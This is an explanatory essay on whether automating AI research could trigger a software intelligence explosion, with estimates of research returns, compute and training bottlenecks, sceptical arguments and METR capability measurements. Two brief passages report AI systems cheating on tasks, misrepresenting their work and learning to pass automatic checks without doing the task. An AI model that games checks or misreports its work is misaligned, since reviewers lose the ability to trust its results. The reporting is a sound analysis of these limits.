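The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the period the estimates cover, whereas in a software feedback loop the hardware stays roughly fixed while the AI workforce grows. The historical data therefore come from more favourable conditions than the loop would have.

Some software improvements, such as the transformer, help mainly in large training runs. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that r would be lower than past data suggest if computing power were fixed or growing slowly.

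Researchers also need computing for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill illustrate this with a standard formula in which research effort is proportional to computing to the power 2/3 times labour to the power 1/3. Doubling both doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 26%. With computing fixed, r falls to a third of its former value. The central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, and even the top of the language-model interval, 3.212, falls to about 1.07.

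The two-thirds weight comes from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, so computing was 59% of the total. Ho and Whitfill estimate about 75% when they count only research staff, include their equity and define research more broadly. They then average the two figures. In a competitive market, a firm's spending on an input should reflect how much that input contributes. This makes the budget a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence for a correction large enough to reverse the conclusion.

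The formula also assumes that extra researchers always help somewhat but never fully make up for missing computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can make up for it, using data on four AI companies, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

Other errors make r look too low. A count of language-model papers misses work in other fields that language-model researchers draw on. The transformer's residual connections, for instance, owe much to computer vision research. OpenAI also draws on academic research that its own budget doesn't include. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than the companies, so counting it would reduce the measured growth in research effort and raise r.

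Most estimates also leave out progress in post-training and in the tools around a model. They treat a more capable model as equivalent to more ordinary researchers, which may undervalue it. But Ho and Whitfill point out that if output were measured as intelligence instead of effective compute, it might have grown much more slowly, which would lower r.

Other errors could bias the estimate of r in either direction. Defining a subfield too narrowly or too broadly distorts r if the researchers wrongly left out or included grew in number at a different rate from the rest. Ho and Whitfill also assumed that software improved at a constant rate, but the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

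They conclude that further statistical work on existing data would add little, and propose experiments. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and see how much progress each group makes. Other experiments could measure how often a method that works on small models also works on large ones, or how much past progress came from better data. The most informative tests would require enough computing power for a leading training run, which few organisations have.

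### Reaching ten times today's pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use the central estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the exponent in the growth rate c · A^(λ−β) is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

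For the growth rate to rise tenfold, quality must double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from an estimate of how fast software progress alone has been reducing the computing needed for training. They then round up to nine doublings to simplify the sum:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

| Doubling | Its length | Time since the start | Software quality | Pace compared with the start |
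|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2× | 1.3× |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 8× | 2.3× |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 months | 32× | 3.9× |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16 months | 128× | 6.6× |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 months | 512× | 11× |

Once the pace reaches ten times today's, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, and software quality would be about 370 times its starting level. A steady doubling every 4.5 months would have raised it only about 14-fold over the same 17 months.

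The tenfold figure is the speed of software progress at the end of the 17 months. The average over the whole period is a bit more than twice today's pace, at which 8.5 doublings would take a little over three years. Much of the increase comes late, with quality rising 32-fold in the first 14 months and another 16-fold in the next three.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. If full automation suddenly enlarged the research workforce, the first doubling would take less than 4.5 months and the whole sequence would shorten in proportion.

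In other respects it is generous. It uses values of r without any correction for fixed computing, and assumes that r stays the same while software improves several hundredfold. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6. Jones's model has λ at 1 or below, because people who work in parallel usually duplicate some effort. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β reliably on their own, but hope that the ratio is still about right.

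A reliable estimate of the ratio r would be enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, at 0.70 and 0.505, r would be the same but the difference would fall from 0.39 to 0.195. Each doubling would then take 87% as long as the one before. Reaching ten times today's pace would take 32 months instead of 17, and software quality would have to rise about 130,000-fold by then. The 17-month estimate is therefore even less certain than the estimates of r, which are themselves uncertain.

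The equation also predicts that software quality would become infinite soon after the period that Chan and colleagues describe. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, all of them together take 4.5/(1 − 0.76) months, or about 19 months, which is less than two months after the pace reaches ten times today's. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down at this extreme, since some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ho and Whitfill similarly object that in Jones's model, infinitely many brilliant researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, when in reality they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

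### Improvement comes in cycles

In August 2026, Ord traced part of this problem to an equation that treats progress as continuous, with each tiny improvement speeding up research immediately. But a better training method barely improves the AI workforce until the company has trained a model with it, so capability rises in steps.

A microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker creates a similar feedback loop. The speaker plays the sound back louder, and the microphone picks it up again. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which is short enough for a continuous equation to describe the growth well. The steps in AI research can last months, and at that length the difference between stepwise and continuous growth matters.

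Suppose every cycle takes the same time and increases A by the square of its current value. Starting from 2, A rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite however steeply the gains rise, because only finitely many cycles finish before any given date and each adds a finite amount. In a continuous equation, this kind of growth would reach infinity in a finite time.

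An asymptote therefore requires a generation time that keeps falling. Ord, who takes the term from the study of how diseases spread, proves that growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many cycles.
- The improvements add up to more than any finite limit.

The first condition is demanding because the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for the total time to stay finite. If successive cycles take 1 month, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, infinitely many fit into two months. If they take 1 month, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the generation time still approaches zero.

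The second condition is much easier to meet. Adding the same amount in every cycle is enough, as is adding slowly shrinking amounts such as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Both conditions are necessary, so even enormous improvements don't produce an asymptote unless the cycles shorten fast enough. If they do, tiny improvements can produce one.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published an example in 1985 that meets both. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. If AI systems did the research behind this trend, each doubling would also make the researchers think twice as fast. Successive doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. Chan and colleagues' example has the same arithmetic, but each step takes 76% as long as the last instead of 50%.

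Ord uses the example to show the mechanism, but doesn't think it could happen in practice. Each improvement in chips has needed more research and money than the one before, and factories can't introduce a new generation of chips arbitrarily fast. An AI company would run into a similar limit if it kept trying to shorten its training runs.

A falling doubling time for software quality means that growth is faster than exponential, but it doesn't necessarily mean that growth is heading for an asymptote. For example, a three-month cycle that improves software 64-fold contains six doublings, an average of one every two weeks. If later cycles also take three months but bring ever larger gains, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same.

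As a rough check on the 17-month example, suppose that each new model joins the research only at the end of a three-month cycle, with the same λ and β and with the first cycle at today's pace. Software quality then takes about 21 months to rise several hundredfold, instead of 17. The correction is fairly small at first but matters more later, because quality is still finite at the 19-month mark and remains so afterwards.

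Ord thinks a lower limit on generation time is particularly likely. Although an AI system can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) in seconds, doing so repeatedly without changing the model would probably soon stop helping. Each cycle of improving pre-training, the long first stage of training, takes months, and replacing the most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these cycles without bringing any of them close to zero.

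If generation time stops falling and each cycle still improves AI by the same percentage, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds this plausible and describes how an intelligence explosion might go. At first, humans do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once research is fully automated and the cycles can't get much shorter, growth is exponential again, but faster than when humans did the research. Finally, AI approaches some upper limit and progress levels off.

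On this course, growth accelerates for a period, as it does in the standard equation with r above 1, but the acceleration ends well before AI reaches its limits. An estimate of r from past data can't show when the acceleration would end. Ord argues that measurements over a limited range also can't establish whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on how the loop behaves at levels nobody has observed. He recommends also tracking how quickly generation times are falling and how far they could fall.

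### How far software alone could go

Even a loop with very short cycles must stop when there are no improvements left to find. Forethought estimates that software alone could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reaches practical limits, though the main text of its essay gives about 12 rather than the 13 in the summary.

The first part, five orders of magnitude, is the gap in learning efficiency between people and the first human-level AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same 100,000-fold figure. The human brain shows that such efficient learning is possible, but not that programmers could achieve it on computer chips. The gap also depends on the assumption that training such an AI takes 10^29 operations. If it took only 10^27, the gap would shrink to three orders of magnitude.

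The other seven orders of magnitude, which come from learning more efficiently than the brain does, are much less certain. Davidson explored the same limit with Houlden in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). In a comment on that work, one of them explains that they interviewed various people about how AI could surpass the brain's efficiency, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and agrees that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range used in their simulations. Forethought's total counts only training efficiency, so improvements in how a finished model uses its computing could add to it.

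The essay equates the total of 12 or 13 orders of magnitude with about four jumps in capability the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if effective compute keeps producing capability at the recent rate. The several-hundredfold improvement in the 17-month example is between two and three orders of magnitude, which is slightly less than one jump and well within Forethought's limit. The million-fold gain that Moorhouse and MacAskill assume would be six orders of magnitude.

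In the continuous equation, software quality would rise by the remaining nine or ten orders of magnitude in less than two months and reach the limit minutes before the asymptote. No company could train a new model in that time at today's speeds, so the time needed to train each generation would almost certainly slow growth before the limit did.

But growth could reach the limit quickly without heading for an asymptote. If the pace stopped rising at ten times today's, software quality would double about every two weeks, and the rest of the 12 orders of magnitude would take about 14 months. Forethought suggests that, as a theoretical maximum, effective compute might double every day, about 100 times the recent pace, partly because developers could implement and test some post-training improvements within a day. Ord's doubts about very short loops apply here, and Forethought expects such improvements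 to run out eventually, after which the time needed to train new models would limit the pace.

Progress could also stop long before 12 orders of magnitude. Ord lists several possible ceilings below the limits of intelligence. Neural networks might be far less efficient than the best possible design, and the loop might never find a better one. Training data might lack information that AI needs for some skills, especially knowledge that people don't put into words. The first systems to enter the loop might have weaknesses that they can't correct in their successors. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude, only slightly beyond the end of the 17-month example. Further progress would then depend on the slower loops through chip design and chip production.

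## What could slow the loop, and possible ways round

The estimates of r, the returns to research effort, already allow for ideas getting harder to find. But experiments also need chips, some tasks may be hard to automate, training a model takes months, and models need something to learn from. Any of these could slow the loop even if r looked well above 1. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. They found only indirect evidence on hard-to-automate tasks and no direct evidence on training time.

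### Computing for experiments

A company with a million automated researchers and no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. The researchers could partly make up for this by designing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, computing and researchers are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, but if σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps research however many researchers there are.

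Whitfill and Wu work out what the software loop needs in each case if the hardware stays fixed.

| σ | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ (the gain from adding researchers) is larger than β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), so r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ times the researchers' share of research input is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so each improvement makes the next one easier to find |

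The middle row is the case Ho and Whitfill assumed when they cut r to a third of its value. The last row nearly rules out the loop, because if β were negative, a fixed team of human researchers could already produce an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep costs down shifts towards whichever input gets cheaper, and the size of the shift indicates how easily one input replaces the other. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 implies that computing and labour are strong substitutes.

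Their second version counts the near-frontier experiments a company can run, instead of its computing power. As the leading models grow, a test may have to grow with them to show whether a method works at that size. The number of experiments is therefore the company's research computing divided by the computing used in its leading training runs.

This changes which input got cheaper. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper while the leading training run becomes a hundred times larger. A given amount of computing then costs a tenth as much, but an experiment on the scale of the leading run costs ten times as much. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a smaller share of their money on staff, which suggests that they could not easily replace experiments with staff. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, which is impossible in theory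 but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments rises too.

Neither estimate is strong. Both use only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure its effect. They acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason. The first version is also fragile, since σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the two results as qualitatively similar, but the lower value is on the other side of the threshold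 in their theory.

A σ slightly below 1 would still limit research much less than a σ of zero. If computing has a weight of two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's formula, an unlimited supply of researchers on fixed hardware could raise research effort about 30-fold with a σ of 0.89, but by at most 50% with a σ of 0.5. At 0.89, AI progress could speed up greatly before the shortage of chips stopped the acceleration.

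The usual reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Developers already predict the performance of large training runs from much smaller ones, and Chan and colleagues think that further research could improve these predictions. They also warn that small experiments may become less informative as the leading models grow. The smallest transformer runs, for example, understated the architecture's advantage over the LSTM, but a researcher who compared runs of two sizes could have seen that the advantage grew with scale.

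If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments, but Whitfill and Wu show that this leaves the condition for acceleration unchanged. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, so that the experiments it needs keep shrinking relative to the leading run. More efficient algorithms don't help in this version, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the leading run by the same factor.

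AI could also reduce the number of experiments it needs. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. A company that could correctly predict the results of half its experiments could skip them, which would in effect double its research computing. Nobody knows how much such judgement could improve. Until someone runs the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose, computing seems the constraint most likely to stop a software-only explosion, since it could push r below 1 on its own.

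### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days and each step has to wait for the one before. AI takes over 95 days of the work, and people still do the other five.

| Speed of AI on its part | Length of project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 14.5 days | 7× |
| 100 times | 6 days | 17× |
| 1,000 times | 5.1 days | 19.6× |
| Instant | 5 days | 20× |

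The 5% of the work that humans still do caps the speed-up at twentyfold. Most of that gain has arrived by the time AI works at 100 times human speed, so making it faster still adds little. Automating more of the work, until humans do only 1%, would raise the cap to a hundredfold.

The limit of twenty applies when more work on one task can't compensate for less on another. Tadepalli's formula gives the same cap in that case, but with his central value for how much tasks can compensate for each other, the cap at 95% automation is about 2,200-fold. Some compensation is usually possible in real research. For example, a team that is short of good judgement about which idea to pursue can try several, if it has enough computing power.

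In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do also shrinks as the technology improves. Whether the remaining tasks stop the loop therefore depends on how quickly AI learns to do them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a model where progress in one field of research speeds up progress in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips make software research more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

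This matters because no field needs an r above 1 on its own. Software research could fall below that and still take part in explosive growth if advances in hardware and a larger economy made up the difference. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. The result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, provided automation advances fast enough.

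The result depends heavily on that condition. The simulation assumes that AI does all software research, so it can't show what happens if the last 5% stays human for a decade. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would limit progress. Ord's point about generation times also applies to the infinite growth in this model. The model gives good reason to think that partial automation across several fields can have a larger combined effect than it seems, but the six-year figure is best read as an illustration.

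Some human tasks, such as reviewing AI's work, may grow as AI does more. According to Chan and colleagues, current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. If people have to review what AI produces, ten times as much output means ten times as much to review. A company could let AI do the reviewing, but it would then need another reason to trust the results.

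### Training time and limits on parallel work

Training a leading model can take three months or more, so at most four successive runs fit into a year. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that runs would stop getting longer by around 2027. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first AI systems able to automate AI development fully could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on fixed hardware. If every new system required a full training run, those months would allow only two or three generations, and each would have to be a large improvement.

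A company has two main ways round this. It can keep improving the same model through post-training until those gains run out. It can also use better training methods to shorten the runs. Suppose research quadruples training efficiency between one run and the next, and the company uses that gain to halve the length of the run and double the model's effective compute. Four successive runs then take 90, 45, 22 and 11 days, or about 170 days in total, and the last model has eight times the effective compute of the first. If the company had kept every run at 90 days, the last model would have 64 times as much, but the four runs would take 360 days.

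So retraining need not stop the acceleration, at least for the first few generations. In the rough check on the 17-month example, three-month cycles delayed a several-hundredfold improvement by only about four months. Retraining becomes a problem later, when the runs get very short, because research would have to quadruple efficiency in the 11 days between one run and the next. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either workaround could go.

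Research also has steps that can't happen at the same time. The growth equation allows for some waste when people work in parallel, but in it, adding researchers always speeds up progress. With a λ of 0.5, a workforce a million times larger makes progress a thousand times as fast. Economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues warn that the equations may fail for very large workforces, citing Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). Bounded parallelizability means that there is a maximum speed-up from doing research in parallel, however many researchers there are.

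If a line of research needs 20 experiments, each designed using the results of the last, and each takes two days to plan and three days to run, the whole sequence takes 100 days. Adding a million researchers might improve each plan but wouldn't shorten the sequence. Faster researchers would shorten it, but only by reducing the planning time. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) quotes at length the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who puts today's AI at about ten times human speed. At that speed, the planning would take four days instead of 40, but the experiments would still take 60, so the whole sequence would take 64 days.

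Workforces may also become more wasteful as they grow. In the Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts more loss and repetition as companies apply more computing and more AI agents to a problem. If Lambert is right, λ falls as the workforce grows, and r falls with it. An estimate of r from a period with thousands of researchers would then be too high for a period with millions. Software progress can go into improving each AI researcher instead of adding copies, but this takes new models, and so more training time.

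### Learning without human examples

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate skills they don't have, so their examples would be of little use for training superhuman systems.

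Developers have found a way round this where a computer can check the answers. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model can then learn from its own work and improve beyond any human example. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming. Patel, whom Smith quotes, notes that the models of 2023 couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

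Patel expects AI research to go the same way because it has similar checks. An AI system can change a training method, train a small model and measure whether the change helped. Chan and colleagues agree that AI agents can test such changes quickly, and contrast this with fields like biology, where feedback from the physical world is slower, noisier or more expensive.

The comparison with mathematics leaves out the computing and time needed to check results. A computer can usually check a formal proof with very little of either, but every test of a training method uses chips, and a test at full scale can take months. AI research therefore gives plentiful feedback on small changes and little on the decisions that matter most, such as which new approach deserves a large training run. Automatic checks can also reward cheating, because a model may learn to pass the test without doing the task.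 So the shortage of data probably won't slow AI's progress on small, measurable improvements. It will still limit larger judgements, because getting the data for those takes a lot of computing and time.

### Ramez Naam's sceptical case

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the rise of cheap solar power and batteries, thinks the loop is much too weak to produce runaway improvement. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. But he calculates that, on the best current data, the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

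Naam's source for the model behind this comparison is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists. The paper lists shortages of human labour and of computing power for experiments and training among the reasons better AI might contribute less to further progress. Chan and colleagues rely on the same paper and agree that the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They differ from Naam mainly on how quickly the loop will strengthen.

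Part of Naam's case is that AI can still automate only short pieces of the research process, which he supports with OpenAI's own data. The remaining bottlenecks would make today's loop weak, but removing them could strengthen it suddenly. Anthropic reports that AI did 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI did 26% of a sequence of tasks instantly, the sequence would speed up only 1.35-fold. At 95%, the speed-up would be twentyfold. A loop that is five or ten times too weak under partial automation could therefore pass the threshold as the last tasks are automated, though Naam would be right to ask for evidence that this will happen soon.

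He also argues that progress keeps getting harder and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money. In Smith's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly argue that AI progress has sped up but each unit of it has cost more than the last. This is true and important, but it doesn't show that the loop would slow, because costs can rise even when r is above 1. If r is 1.5, keeping up the pace after software quality doubles takes 59% more research effort, and the loop supplies 100% more. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the effort, and the loop supplies only half of that.

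This answer works only if the extra resources are researchers. If progress also needs more chips, the software loop doesn't supply them, and Naam's objection becomes the problem of computing for experiments. His case there is strong, because with Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed computing, the loop would be too weak even after full automation.

The argument also relies on there being no sign of acceleration yet. Since Naam wrote, METR has published an assessment of Anthropic that suggests otherwise. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two, with about 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check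 the estimate properly. Even without METR's estimate, the absence of acceleration would be weak evidence about full automation, because in the 17-month example, which starts with AI already doing all the research, the pace rises by less than a third over the first doubling of software quality.

Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. Chan and colleagues concede that success on benchmarks sometimes fails to make people more productive, and GPT-6's debugging failures are an example of what benchmarks can miss. In a follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would add as much as many people believe. The limits on parallel work give him good reason for doubt, but they are a weaker objection to a loop that produces better researchers as well as more of them.

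These replies show that the loop's present weakness is a poor guide to its strength after full automation, but not that it would be strong enough. Naam himself says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the question needs better data.

### The slower loops through chips

If a lack of computing power stalls software progress, AI could still help supply more computing power through the two slower loops Forethought describes: improving chip technology (the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC) and producing more chips. Forethought's figures are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

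| Loop | Main delay | Room to increase effective compute | Chance of accelerating on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months | 10^12 | about 50% |
| Chip technology | many months | 10^6 | about 65% |
| Chip production | years | 10^5 | about 80% |

Forethought thinks the slower loops are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those inputs include equipment as well as researchers, so the figure for researchers alone must be lower, but Forethought still expects it to be above one. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which is enough for steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes growth faster than exponential. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop, although innovation has more than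 made up for such shortages so far.

Forethought estimates a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together would accelerate, and a 90% chance for all three loops, because the loops add to one another. More chips would also raise the limit on software research, since Whitfill and Wu's conditions assume fixed hardware. But if useful experiments have to match the size of the leading training run, more chips help only if computing for research grows faster than the leading run. If both grow tenfold, companies can run no more experiments of that size than before.

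Both chip loops would start later than the software loop. Much of the knowledge in chipmaking passes from master to apprentice outside AI companies, which makes it hard to collect as training data. The tasks are also more varied than in software, and many of the experiments are physical. Once AI has designed a better chip, manufacturers still have to fit the new technology into their factories and produce a large stock of chips. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

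Chips have room to improve by much more than they normally would in a decade. Forethought expects about a hundredfold gain in chip technology within the current approach, and a millionfold gain if chips approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Computing per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take between 11 and 12 years and a millionfold gain about 35. If AI made hardware progress ten times faster, they would take about 14 months and three and a half years, and the time to refit factories would probably become the tighter limit.

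Chip production could grow by another five orders of magnitude using energy captured on Earth, and by nine more if people could capture all the sun's output from space. Even if production doubled every year, it would rise only about a thousandfold in a decade, and the first five orders of magnitude would take 17 years. In Forethought's gradual scenario, neither software nor chip design is enough to make progress accelerate. AI capability at first grows about as fast as it did between 2020 and 2024, then speeds up as robots build more factories, until it doubles in months or less.

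## How fast capability is rising, and how much of the speed is due to AI

If AI is already speeding up AI research, capability should be rising faster than it used to, and by more than extra computing power can explain. Several groups tried to measure this in 2025 and 2026 and found good evidence that progress has sped up in programming and mathematics. There is much less evidence on how much of the speed-up AI has caused, and most of it comes from one company.

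### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's success rates at different task lengths. A model that succeeds on 90% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of three-hour tasks would have a time horizon of one hour.

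A one-hour horizon means that the tasks take people an hour, and the AI may finish them in minutes. Success half the time is also a low standard for work that somebody depends on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) noted that the best model at the time succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 1 hour 10 minutes, when the usual 50% horizon was already several hours.

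In March 2025 the leading model's horizon was about an hour, and METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Going from one hour on the earlier tasks to 27 on the new ones in 20 months implies a doubling every 4.2 months. These figures don't contradict each other, because the rate depends on which tasks and dates one compares.

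Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in the time horizon would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been expanding reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing, which they can do only while reinforcement learning takes a small part of the budget. The argument is sensible, but the horizon was still growing at the tenfold rate in November 2026.

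### Why measurement is getting harder

Timing three people on each of thirty 27-hour tasks would take 2,430 hours of skilled work, more than a year for one person. If the horizon grew tenfold again, a person would need almost seven working weeks for each attempt at a task of the new length.

METR therefore estimates many of the human times. When it updated its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). With the new tasks, the upper end of its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older ones. METR also found that the trend depended somewhat on the mix of tasks.

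A second difficulty is that the 27-hour figure covers only tasks whose answers a computer can check. Much of AI research can't be checked this way. Nobody can quickly score the choice of a research direction, for example. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

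The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the magazine that the shortfall on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. But a score of zero doesn't show the trend, because nearly useful designs and hopeless ones both score zero. Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on tasks that are hard to score. They also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people in the study on coding and optimisation tasks.

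The gap between these two kinds of task matters more to the feedback loop than the 27 hours. If an AI were excellent at writing and running experiments but poor at choosing them, people would still have to choose them, and that would limit the pace.

### A single shift or continuing acceleration

A time horizon that grows tenfold every year gains more hours each year than it did the year before, even if the growth rate never changes. To test whether the growth rate had risen, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures in April 2026. One of the measures was the logarithm of the time horizon. The simplest curve was a straight line, meaning steady progress, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

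Epoch fitted each curve to the early data only and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added another observation and repeated the test. This makes it harder for a flexible curve to score best just by fitting past data closely.

On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as steeply. In this account, progress sped up once, when companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, and then continued at a new steady rate. A strengthening feedback loop should instead make the pace keep rising.

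Epoch couldn't rule out continuing acceleration, since several curves that bend upwards predicted almost as well on individual measures. It also couldn't isolate the cause of the shift, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer within the same few months.

WeirdML V2, the measure that shows no acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training has not focused on such conditions. If that explains why WeirdML V2 differs from the other measures, the speed-up may be largely limited to the kinds of work that companies trained their models to do.

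### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public data leave out the models companies use internally, which are the ones that would be speeding up research. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

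METR could only compare Anthropic with its own past, whereas the ideal experiment would compare it with an identical company that used no AI. METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index. METR estimated how fast AECI scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025, and how fast they have risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
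|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same data under other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

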